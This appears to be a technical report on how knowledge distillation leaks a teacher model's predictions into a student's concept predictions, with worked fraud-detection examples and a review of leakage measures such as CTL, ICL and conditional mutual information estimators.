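# Leakage of teacher predictions into concept-based student explanations in knowledge distillation

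## Teachers, students and explanations made of concepts

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Its original purpose was to turn a large model into a small one that needs less computation to run. It can also be used to explain classifiers, many of which are black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output. To explain such a teacher, the student first predicts a few concepts, which are human-readable properties of the input such as "suspicious device". It then uses those predictions to compute a score meant to match the teacher's.

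The weakness of this arrangement is that training penalises the student for differing from the teacher's score, and can reduce the difference partly by adjusting the concept predictions. A prediction for "suspicious device" may then carry information about the teacher's score as well as about the device. Teacher leakage is this extra information about the teacher's score. Most research on leakage studies models that learn from true labels without a teacher, so it matters which setting each result comes from.

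### What a soft target carries

Take a payment that an online retailer's classifier scores at 0.80 for fraud, and suppose the payment later turns out to be fraudulent. An ordinary model would train on the label, which is 1. A distilled student trains on the 0.80, which is its soft target. The usual penalty is binary cross-entropy, where t is the target and s the student's score:

L = −[t · log(s) + (1 − t) · log(1 − s)]

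With a label of 1, only the first term remains and the loss keeps falling as s approaches 1, but with a target of 0.80, the loss is lowest at s = 0.80. In natural logarithms, the loss is 0.50 there, 0.69 at s = 0.50 and 0.93 at s = 0.99, so a student that is nearly certain of fraud has a higher loss than one that is undecided at 0.50. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit (its raw output, before it is converted to a value between 0 and 1) is s − t, so whenever the score is above or below the target, the gradient reaches whatever the score is computed from.

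Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked with many classes, so their soft target is a list of probabilities, one for each class. Even the small probabilities are informative. For example, a network shown a car may give "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one far higher than it gives "carrot". To increase the influence of these small probabilities in training, the researchers divided every logit by a temperature T before converting the logits to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even when T is above 1. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained on labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets at T = 20. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected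 one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set.

Digits have regularities that a student might partly learn without the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed such regularities. They scattered points in a plane, assigned each point one of 20 classes at random, and trained a teacher until it had memorised all of them. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students trained on the class alone got about 6% right, close to the 5% expected from guessing, while those trained on the teacher's soft labels, at temperature 20, got about 66%. Because the classes were random, the training points and their classes can't predict the class of a held-out point, so the extra accuracy has to come from the teacher's scores.

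A teacher can leak held-out labels even if it outputs only one number per example, as a fraud teacher does for each payment. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a student on the logits of a two-class logistic regression teacher with 1,600 random input features, using 80% of the data. Once the student had about as many examples as there were features, it classified at least 99% of the held-out fifth correctly. This happens because each logit gives one linear equation in the teacher's weights, and 1,600 independent equations determine 1,600 weights.

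These tasks are synthetic, and the teacher and student share an architecture with no intermediate concepts. They show that the teacher's scores carry a lot of information beyond the label, but not where that information goes when the student must also predict concepts.

### Concepts between the input and the score

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first part, g, turns the input x into concept predictions, and the second part, f, computes the output from those predictions alone. Their CBMs graded knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and identified bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

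*ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022), an early system for distilling a black-box model into concepts, provides a workable list of six concepts for fraud, including "suspicious device" and "good customer history". Among payments that fraud analysts labelled by hand, a suspicious device appeared in 20.6% of the fraudulent ones and 8.8% of the legitimate ones, while good customer history appeared in 14.3% and 27.9%, respectively. Both concepts shift the odds of fraud, but neither is close to conclusive.

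In an invented student with just these two concepts, the logit is −1, plus 3 times the prediction for "suspicious device", minus 2 times the prediction for "good customer history". For the payment above, g predicts 0.90 and 0.20, so the logit is −1 + 2.7 − 0.4 = 1.3. This corresponds to a score of 0.79, compared with the teacher's 0.80. If an analyst checked the device and found it harmless, she could replace the 0.90 with 0 and recompute, and the score would drop to 0.20. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, and it makes sense only if the 0.90 was a prediction about the device.

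Whether it was depends a good deal on training. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns separately to predict the output from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns first, from the concept labels only. Then f learns from g's predictions, with g frozen.
- In joint training, both parts learn together on a weighted sum, the output loss plus λ times the concept loss.

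In distillation, the teacher's score replaces the true outcome, so the output loss becomes the distillation loss. Only joint training uses this loss to train g. When λ is very large, joint training behaves like sequential training, and as λ approaches 0, the concepts drop out of the objective.

Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), but f learns from clean labels and then receives noisy predictions in use. Sequential training removes that mismatch. Joint training is usually more accurate. On the bird task, with true labels and no teacher, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 24.0% for independent, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint training, compared with 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. On the x-rays, joint training was no more accurate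 than sequential training.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested where the extra accuracy comes from by training bottlenecks with a single concept each and comparing them with an oracle that received the concept's true value. The joint models had much lower error than the oracle, so their concept predictions must have carried other information about the target. The independent and sequential models performed about as well as the oracle, as expected, since their training gives g no reason to encode the target. This result also comes from models trained on true labels, but joint distillation similarly rewards g for encoding extra information, in this case about the teacher's score.

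### Replacing the teacher or running beside it

A distilled student can either replace the teacher and make the decisions itself, or serve as a surrogate explainer while the teacher continues to make them. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the corresponding distinction in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, between self-interpretable models and post-hoc explanation of existing models.

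Replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one lowers accuracy, and distillation is used to recover some of the loss. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) does this by training simpler, interpretable students on soft targets. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) presents a current example for images, CBM-Suite. On a 100-class version of the ImageNet photo collection, its concept model reached 82.27% accuracy without a teacher and 85.47% with one. The teacher, a linear classifier on the same image features, reached 91.30%, about six points more than the distilled student. The distillation loss in CBM-Suite trains only the final layer, after the concept predictor is finished, but Tapli and colleagues still want their distilled models checked for leakage.

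Some replacement students use the teacher to pick the concepts. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of automatically discovered patterns. In each round, it adds the pattern that best accounts for what the student still misses in the teacher's output. The final predictor is then trained on true labels, but the teacher's scores, including its mistakes, have already shaped the concept vocabulary.

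A surrogate explainer does not change the teacher's accuracy because it has no part in the decision. The retailer's classifier keeps its weights and still approves or blocks the payment, while the student's score only supports the explanation. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of frauds a model catches when it may wrongly flag at most 5% of legitimate payments. The black-box network caught 63.35%, and a joint CBM that made the decisions itself caught 47.47%. When the same kind of CBM was trained as a surrogate on the black box's scores, it came within about 4 points of those scores on average (on a scale of 0 to 100), and fraud detection stayed at 63.35% because the black box still made the decisions.

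The bottleneck probably accounts for only part of the 16-point gap, since the CBM trained on 460,000 uncertain payments out of the 4.8 million available. Bento and colleagues found a smaller gap by the same measure: 60.59% for a self-explaining model, 65.55% for an ordinary neural network and 68.31% for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. Even a five-point gap means a lot of missed fraud for a retailer, which makes the surrogate attractive.

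Bento and colleagues distinguish two parts of the explanation the analyst receives: a list of the concepts present in the payment, and how much each one contributed to the score. In the invented example, the 0.90 for "suspicious device" belongs to the first part, and the 2.7 it adds to the logit belongs to the second. An analyst can check the 0.90 by looking at the device. The 2.7 describes how the student computes its score, and it is informative about the teacher only to the extent that the student imitates the teacher well. Leakage damages both parts because each contribution is computed from the concept prediction. If the 0.90 contains part of the teacher's prediction, the explanation attributes that part to the device.

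### Fidelity, concept accuracy and task accuracy

Three further measures of a student's quality recur throughout this literature and are easy to confuse. The table shows how the invented student does on three invented payments. For each concept, it gives the true value first (1 for present, 0 for absent) and then the prediction.

| Payment | Outcome | Teacher's score | Student's score | Suspicious device | Good customer history |
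|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fraud | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1 / 0.90 | 0 / 0.20 |
| B | legitimate | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 / 0.10 | 1 / 0.80 |
| C | fraud | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 / 0.40 | 0 / 0.20 |

Fidelity measures how close the student's score is to the teacher's. Both fraud papers compute it as 1 minus the mean absolute error. The differences here are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10, which average 0.05, so fidelity is 0.95.

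Concept accuracy compares the concept predictions with the concept labels. Moreira and colleagues round each prediction at 0.5, find the share that are correct for each concept, and average over the concepts. The student gets the device right in two of the three payments and the history right in all three, so its concept accuracy is 83%. Bento and colleagues instead use the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a concept's scores rank the payments that have the concept above those that lack it.

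Task accuracy compares a model's output with what really happened. With a cut-off of 0.5, the teacher is right about all three payments. The student is right about only two, despite a fidelity of 0.95, because it puts payment C just on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the student replaces the teacher, this fraudulent payment goes through. If the student is a surrogate, the teacher still stops the payment, but the analyst reads an explanation that favours letting it through. Real fraud studies avoid plain accuracy because fraud is rare. In the retailer's data, it made up 2% of transactions, so a model that never flagged fraud would be 98% accurate.

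Suppose training now raises the device prediction from 0.90 to 0.93 for payment A and from 0.10 to 0.23 for payment B, although nothing about either device has changed. The student's scores become 0.80 and 0.13, equal to the teacher's, and fidelity rises from 0.95 to 0.97. Concept accuracy stays at 83% because neither prediction has crossed 0.5.

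## What counts as leakage, and how it is measured

In the last example, neither fidelity nor concept accuracy showed that the device predictions had moved away from the facts about the device. A measure of leakage has to capture how much a concept prediction reveals about the teacher's score to someone who already knows whether the concept is present.

### Information beyond the true concept

Information theory expresses uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable, H, is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin with two heads. Conditional entropy, H(Y | C), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows C. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, both use these quantities to define leakage in a CBM:

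I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Y is the true label, C the true concepts and Ĉ the model's predictions of those concepts. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label once the true concepts are known, and H(Y | Ĉ, C) is the uncertainty that remains once the model's predictions are known too. The difference between them is called conditional mutual information. It is 0 if the predictions merely reproduce the true concepts, because they then add no information about the label.

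Neither paper involves a teacher. For a distilled student, the teacher's score T can take the place of Y:

Teacher leakage = I(T; Ĉ | C) = H(T | C) − H(T | Ĉ, C)

This substitution is this report's own adaptation, and it changes what the quantity covers. T and Y differ wherever the teacher is wrong, so a student that encodes the teacher's mistakes leaks information about T that is useless for predicting Y. T is also continuous, whereas Y is a class. The entropy of a continuous number depends on its scale and can be negative, and a prediction that determined T exactly would carry infinitely many bits about it. Sorting the scores into bands or reducing them to the teacher's decision to block or approve avoids these problems.

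Suppose half of all payments come from a suspicious device, the teacher blocks half of all payments, and the two are unrelated, like two fair coins. A student gives these device predictions:

| Suspicious device (C) | Teacher's decision (T) | Device prediction (Ĉ) |
|---|---|---|
| present | block | 0.9 |
| present | approve | 0.8 |
| absent | block | 0.2 |
| absent | approve | 0.1 |

Every prediction is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. Every payment with a suspicious device also scores higher than every payment without one, so the area under the ROC curve is 1. But knowing C gives no information about T, so H(T | C) is 1 bit, while C and the prediction together determine T, so H(T | Ĉ, C) is 0. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way decision. The difference between a 0.9 and a 0.8 reflects only the teacher's decision, but an analyst comparing them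 would conclude that the first device looks more suspicious.

Rounding turns the four predictions into 1, 1, 0 and 0. They now equal the true concept, and the leakage is 0.

This works because the rounded predictions contain no errors. Under the formula above, rounded predictions leak if their errors depend on T. For example, a student that called a harmless device suspicious whenever the teacher blocked the payment would leak even after rounding. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats independently trained models with rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rounded concepts leaked, though less than soft ones.

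### A baseline that never saw the teacher

A concept model can have positive leakage under this definition without any contact with the teacher. Suppose half of the suspicious devices show blatant signs of tampering and half show faint ones. A model trained only on concept labels gives the blatant cases 0.9 and the faint ones 0.7. The teacher, using the same payment data, blocks 80% of the payments with blatant signs and 20% of those with faint signs. For payments from suspicious devices, the uncertainty about the teacher's decision is 1 bit, and seeing the concept score reduces it to 0.72 bits. The concept score therefore carries 0.28 bits about T, but only because both models respond to the same evidence, and the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 reflects a real difference between the devices.

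*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a synthetic benchmark for concept models, with true labels in place of a teacher. The benchmark contains small pictures of two types of fictional robot, which differ in body parts such as the head, mouth and feet. The researchers trained the concept detectors of a standard CBM on concept labels alone, but the detectors' predictions still scored 0.0523 on a scale from 0 to 1 for extra information about the robot's type.

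The feet are a likely source of leakage. The training robots had six of the ten possible foot shapes, and each of the six was a concept. A robot with one of the other four shapes has none of these concepts, but a detector for a similar shape may respond to it. That response indicates whether the feet are pointed, which affects the robot's type.

So a positive value of I(T; Ĉ | C) does not show that distillation caused the leakage. The part caused by distillation is the excess over a concept-only model:

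Excess = I(T; Ĉ | C) for the distilled student − I(T; Ĉ | C) for the concept-only model

The student and the concept-only model need the same architecture, training inputs and concept labels, and should differ only in that the concept-only model is trained without the distillation loss. If the student with the four scores had been trained on the payments just described, it would carry 1 bit of information about T on the ones from suspicious devices. The concept-only model would carry 0.28 bits, so the excess would be 0.72 bits. Training runs can also differ by chance, so the comparison needs several runs of each model.

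Subtracting the baseline also helps when concept labels are wrong. In practice, C is what an annotator recorded. If she missed a suspicious device, a model that correctly detects it has information beyond her label, and the formula counts that information as leakage. A concept-only model of the same design will tend to detect the same devices, so much of this false leakage cancels out.

A sequentially trained student has no excess, because its concept predictor is a concept-only model. But its output layer still learns from the soft scores and can use any information they contain. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier work in which sequential models leaked about as much as joint ones, whereas Margeloiu and colleagues found that their sequential models did no better than an oracle with the true concept. Researchers also disagree about whether this remaining leakage is harmful.

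### Problems that resemble teacher leakage

Leakage between concepts occurs when the prediction for one concept carries information about another. For example, a student might raise its prediction for "suspicious device" whenever the customer has a poor history. This would mislead an analyst about the device, but I(T; Ĉ | C) can still be 0 because C contains every true concept, including the history. Parisini and colleagues note that this kind of leakage can help a model correct its errors, since a badly predicted concept can be partly recovered from the others.

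A bypass is a second path from the payment data to the student's output. It can let the student match the teacher without any leakage into its concept predictions. The explanation is then incomplete, because part of the score does not depend on the concepts. The terminology is not settled, and Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage itself as signals that "bypass the concept bottleneck", although their formula measures only information inside the concept predictions.

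Students can also copy a teacher's bias without leakage. If the teacher gives too little weight to good customer history, a faithful student learns a small weight for that concept. The student may predict the concept with complete accuracy, and its explanation correctly shows how little the history counted.

Ordinary concept errors differ from leakage. In the earlier table, the student gave payment C a device prediction of 0.40 although the device was suspicious. If such mistakes come from poor data and are unrelated to the teacher's score, they lower concept accuracy but carry no information about T. Distillation gradients can also cause uninformative errors, so contamination of the concept predictions includes more than leakage.

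Privacy researchers use "leakage" to mean the exposure of information about the people or examples in a model's training data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested whether an attacker with access to a distilled student can work out which examples its teacher was trained on. In one case, the target was a photograph of a red parrot that was not in the student's training data. Using the student's predictions on ten other images, only two of them of birds, the attack was 73% accurate at determining whether the parrot was in the teacher's training set, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment shows again how much a teacher's scores can transmit, but it did not involve concepts. A student could expose its teacher's training data and still predict every concept correctly, or keep that data private and predict concepts incorrectly.

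### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues developed a pair of scores that later work has adopted. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares the information that a predicted concept carries about the label with the information that the true concept carries. For concept i:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; Y) − I(c_i; Y)] / H(Y))

The lower-case letters stand for a single concept, and I(a; b) without a condition is the number of bits that a and b share. Dividing by H(Y) keeps the result between 0 and 1. A negative difference means the model learned the concept poorly, and the formula replaces the difference with 0. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts. If the teacher's decision T replaces Y, the four-score student has a CTL of 1, because its prediction carries 1 bit about T, the true concept carries none, and H(T) is 1.

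Interconcept leakage (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

Some concepts really do occur together, and subtracting the second fraction removes this relationship. The researchers then average the remaining dependence between the predictions over all pairs.

Neither formula can be applied directly to a data set, because the true probabilities are unknown. Parisini and colleagues estimate entropy and mutual information with the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger method, which uses the distance between each data point and its nearest neighbours (three, in their experiments). They judge that model A leaks more than model B if both scores are clearly higher for A, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about equal. If one score is higher and the other lower, the comparison is inconclusive.

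The validation of CTL and ICL used true labels throughout, on three kinds of synthetic data and two sets of real images. One check used independently trained models with rounded concepts, which should not leak. For these models, CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from 0 on any data set tested, but an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), was above 0 every time. OIS is computed by training small networks to predict each true concept from the model's prediction of another concept.

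They also compared pairs of models that looked the same on ordinary measures. On images of 3D shapes, two joint CBMs both reached 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy, one trained with a weight λ of 0.1 on the concept loss and the other with 0.01. The researchers then fed each model the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a new output layer trained on true concepts. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as the new layer, while the other fell 67 percentage points short, so it must have relied on something in its own concept predictions that the true concepts lacked. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in this pair and in two others.

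The shortfall in accuracy with true concepts also served as the yardstick for a larger comparison. The researchers trained models with many values of λ (60 or more models on each synthetic data set) and correlated each leakage score with the shortfall:

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical toy data, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Numerical toy data, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
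| Flat shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlation is statistically significant on all eight data sets and higher than that of OIS on each. ICL's correlation is significant on five data sets, and on three it is slightly lower than that of OIS, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform OIS on every data set. In the skin-lesion test, the one closest to medical use, CTL's correlation of 0.49 means that it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall.

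The researchers acknowledge that the yardstick can miss leakage. A large shortfall shows that a model leaks, but a model with a small shortfall may leak too. Some of the unexplained variation may therefore be leakage that CTL detected and the yardstick missed.

CTL has a further weakness that follows from its formula. For a single concept, the rules of mutual information give

I(ĉ; T) − I(c; T) = I(T; ĉ | c) − I(T; c | ĉ)

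The first term on the right is teacher leakage, and the second is the information about T that the true concept contains but the prediction lacks. CTL subtracts the second term from the first, so it can understate leakage when the concept is poorly learned.

Suppose the teacher blocks half of all payments, and the presence of a suspicious device matches its decision in 89% of cases. A student ignores the device and outputs a noisy copy of the teacher's decision as its "device" prediction, which also matches the decision in 89% of cases, with independent errors. The true concept and the prediction each carry about 0.5 bits about the teacher's decision T, so CTL is 0, but the conditional measure gives 0.21 bits. The student's concept accuracy is still 80%.

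CTL can also overstate leakage because it compares each prediction only with its own true concept. For example, a device prediction that encodes customer history can raise CTL even when I(T; Ĉ | C), which takes all the true concepts into account, is 0. Averaging can hide leakage, since strong leakage in one of 112 bird attributes barely changes the mean. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the scores of individual concepts, especially before an intervention.

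CTL and ICL do not work as defined for models that represent each concept by a vector of several numbers. The estimator's bias depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting a value for a one-dimensional true concept from a value for a 16-dimensional vector gives a meaningless result. The researchers drop the subtraction for these models and compare them only with one another.

### Classifiers, trees and prediction gaps

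Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional measure directly by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts alone, and the other from the true concepts together with the model's predictions. The average log loss of each classifier estimates the corresponding entropy, and the difference between the two losses is the estimated leakage. In the four-score example, a classifier given only C can predict T no better than chance, so its loss is 1 bit. A classifier also given Ĉ can assign probability 1 to the correct value of T, so its loss is 0. The researchers calibrate both classifiers first, because an overconfident classifier has a high loss even when it is usually right.

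The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with adjustable leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. Some determined the true concepts, and others affected the simulated concept predictions and the label but not the true concepts. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage. The researchers did this in 30 steps, with five runs per step, for several sample sizes, noise levels and numbers of concepts. The estimates fell as expected in nearly all settings. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, gave the steadiest results. Random forests were the least reliable and often produced negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. Negative estimates can arise because the method subtracts two separately estimated quantities, each with its own error.

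These experiments show that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that it equals the true number of bits. The researchers did not test it on real data. In a preliminary experiment with actual joint CBMs on 10,000 synthetic examples, the estimate fell as λ rose. Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern with CTL and ICL, except that leakage levelled off above 0 and sometimes rose again at very high λ.

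Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing leakage by I(X; Y | C), the information about the label that the input X contains beyond the concepts. With true labels, this requires a third classifier. In distillation, the input determines T completely if the teacher always gives the same input the same score and the student sees the same input as the teacher. The divisor is then H(T | C), which the method already estimates. The ratio is the share of the teacher's information beyond the concepts that ended up in the concept predictions. For the four-score student, it is 100%.

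A decision tree can show where the leakage occurs. Ragkousis and Parbhoo first build a tree that predicts the label from the true concepts, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a concept is present. Each final group, or leaf, contains examples with the same answers. They then test whether a soft concept prediction can divide a leaf further in a way that helps to predict the label. If it can, the reduction in entropy from the split is the estimated leakage for that group:

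Leakage ≈ H(Y_s) − [(n₁/n) H(Y_s1) + (n₂/n) H(Y_s2)]

Here s is the leaf, with n examples, and s₁ and s₂ are the two parts it is split into, with n₁ and n₂ examples. In the four-score example, with T as the label, the leaf for suspicious devices contains equal numbers of blocked and approved payments, so its entropy is 1 bit. A split at 0.85 separates them perfectly, which removes the full bit of entropy.

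The new splits must use the same minimum group size as the original tree, because otherwise a further split might succeed merely by allowing smaller groups. Unlike an average over the whole data set, the result lets an analyst see which payments the leakage affects. But a search through many possible splits will find some that help by chance, so the estimate needs confirmation on new data.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, avoid entropy altogether and compare how well true and predicted concepts predict the label. The oracle experiment of Margeloiu and colleagues applied this idea to one concept. To cover a whole set of k concepts, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first concept,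 on the first two, and so on up to all k. One classifier receives the true values and the other the predictions. The measure, LEAK, is based on the gap in their F1 scores (which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found):

LEAK = [1 / (k · Z)] × Σ max(F1 from predictions − F1 from true values, 0)

The sum runs over the k steps, and Z scales the maximum to 1. The order matters because concepts with little relation to the label should be nearly useless for predicting it. If the predictions for those concepts still predict the label well, they must contain other information. In the researchers' example, a face classifier's prediction for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps the classifier identify men.

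The test is easy to run, and for a distilled student the teacher's decision can replace the label. However, a linear classifier misses some of the leakage. Given only the device score from the four-score example, it can only apply one cut-off, and the best cut-off gets three of the four cases right. With the true concept as a second input, it gets all four right, because T = 10 × Ĉ − 7 × C − 1 holds exactly in every row. Even a linear test therefore benefits from conditioning on the true concept, as the formula for teacher leakage does.

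All these measures require concept labels on the test data. Controls that replace the concepts with random ones can be run without labels, but they test whether fidelity depends on meaningful concepts at all.

### A low score from a model that ignores its concepts

In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL and ICL for four kinds of concept model. They also rounded each model's concept predictions to 0 or 1 and recorded the change in accuracy. Rounding preserves the answers about which concepts are present but removes any other information the model was using.

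| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with own rounded answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage as measured by CTL and ICL. But until someone intervenes on a concept, it predicts the robot's type from the image without using its concept predictions, so there is no reason for those predictions to contain extra information about the type. When the researchers retrained the model without the concept terms in its loss, its accuracy rose by about 8 points. The low scores are correct as measures of leakage, but they are not evidence that the concepts explain the model's prediction.

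The rounding test reveals the problem because an intervention makes the energy-based model use the concepts instead of the image. On three sets of automatically produced concepts, the model's score on the robots involved fell by 40 to 45 points after this switch.

The standard CBM's concept predictions, by contrast, contain some extra information about the robot's type, but rounding them changes nothing, so the model does not benefit from the finer detail. CTL measures whether extra information is present, while the rounding test measures whether the output depends on it. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little, but the energy-based model's CTL is only about one-thirtieth of the standard CBM's.

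The equivalent test for a distilled student is to round its concept predictions, recompute the output and measure how far fidelity falls. A fall alone would not distinguish a bypass, which caused the energy-based model's loss of accuracy, from leaky concept predictions. Rounding also removes legitimate differences in confidence, such as between a device scored at 0.55 and one scored at 0.95, so the right comparison is again a concept-only model with soft scores.

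## Distillation gradients that alter the concept predictions

ConceptDistil, the source of the fraud concepts in the earlier examples, is the published experiment closest to the comparison that the excess formula requires. Bento and colleagues presented it in 2022 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained three versions of the student, and in two of them the distillation loss cannot alter the concept predictions. Those two versions should prevent what Bento and colleagues call task contamination, in which gradients that improve the match with the teacher make an already accurate concept model worse at predicting concepts.

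### From a payment to a weighted average

The student consists of two networks that take the same payment as input. The concept network starts with three to five layers that serve all six concepts, then splits into a separate branch of three to seven layers for each concept. Every branch ends in a concept prediction c between 0 and 1. The attention network has one to four layers and produces a weight α for each concept. Its last step, a softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The student's score is then

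s = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α₆c₆

The contribution of each concept is its weight times its prediction.

Since the score is a weighted average of the concept predictions, it always lies between the lowest and highest of them, and no concept can contribute negatively. This is a problem for "good customer history", which points away from fraud. Suppose a payment has a prediction of 0.90 for good customer history and 0.05 for each of the other five concepts, and the teacher gives it a fraud score of 0.08. To match that score, the attention network must put about 96.5% of the weight on the five concepts that are probably absent. In the explanation, good customer history then adds 0.03 to the fraud score, even if it was the main factor in the teacher's low score.

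Training minimises a combined loss:

L = λ × distillation loss + (1 − λ) × concept loss

The distillation loss is the binary cross-entropy between the student's score and the teacher's. The concept loss is the average of six binary cross-entropies, one per concept. Here λ weights the distillation loss, so a high λ favours fidelity. Parisini et al. and Koh et al. attach λ to the concept loss instead, so a high λ in their work favours the concepts.

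### How far the gradient can move a concept prediction

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for a student with a single concept. Its attention weight is then 1, and the student's score equals the concept prediction c. Let t be the teacher's score and p the true probability of the concept, meaning the share of payments with exactly these inputs that have it. The loss is

λ · BCE(t, c) + (1 − λ) · BCE(p, c)

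where BCE is the binary cross-entropy, with the target written first. Binary cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms add up to a single one, BCE(λt + (1 − λ)p, c). It is lowest when c equals the target, which gives the best concept prediction:

c* = λt + (1 − λ)p

For a true probability of 0.3, a teacher's score of 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the best prediction is 0.55. The student's prediction is then that the device is more likely suspicious than not, although it is harmless in seven out of ten such payments. If the teacher's score had been 0.1, the best prediction for the same device would have been 0.20. The difference between the two predictions comes entirely from the teacher, so this is leakage as well as contamination.

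With more concepts, the shift can be larger. The concept loss is an average over K concepts, so each concept has a weight of only (1 − λ)/K, while the distillation loss keeps its full weight λ. If all the attention goes to one concept, the best prediction for it is

c* = [Kλt + (1 − λ)p] / [Kλ + (1 − λ)]

For six concepts and λ = 0.5, this is (2.4 + 0.15) / 3.5, or about 0.73. The table gives the result at both ends of the λ range that Bento and colleagues searched for their main results, again for p = 0.3 and t = 0.8.

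| λ | One concept | Six concepts, all attention on one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

To keep the prediction at 0.35 or below with six concepts, λ would have to be under about 0.02, far below that range.

These figures assume that the concept network can give each payment its ideal prediction without affecting any other payment, and that training reaches the minimum. Real networks do neither perfectly, and ConceptDistil's shared layers, dropout and weight penalties restrict the predictions further. The figures also treat p as the true probability, but the concept labels for training came from another model, so in practice p is that model's estimate.

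The assumption about attention does not always hold, because training also adjusts the attention weights. If the teacher's score lies between the lowest and the highest true probability, a flexible enough attention network can match it while every concept prediction stays at p. Both losses are then at their minimum, and changing any concept prediction would raise the total loss. If the score lies outside that range, attention alone cannot match it. The total loss is then lowest when all the attention weight is on the concept with the probability nearest the score and only that concept's prediction moves, which is the case in the formula.

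The payments most at risk are those the teacher considers fraudulent for a reason that none of the concepts covers. Suppose the teacher gives such a payment a fraud probability of 0.8, and no concept has a true probability above 0.3. The student raises its prediction for the most likely concept to 0.73. If that concept is "suspicious device", the analyst will spend time investigating an ordinary phone.

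While the attention weights are still changing, contamination can reach more payments and more concepts. The slope of the weighted distillation loss with respect to the logit of concept i is

λ · αᵢ · (s − t) · cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) / [s(1 − s)]

For a single concept, this reduces to λ(s − t), the slope from the first section multiplied by λ. With several concepts, the sign depends only on whether the student's score is above or below the teacher's. Early in training, when the weights are roughly equal, the distillation gradient therefore pushes all six concept predictions up for a payment with a high teacher score and down for one with a low score. The shared layers can also pass changes on to concepts that receive little attention. The concept loss pulls the predictions back, but whether it does so fully depends on λ and the length of training.

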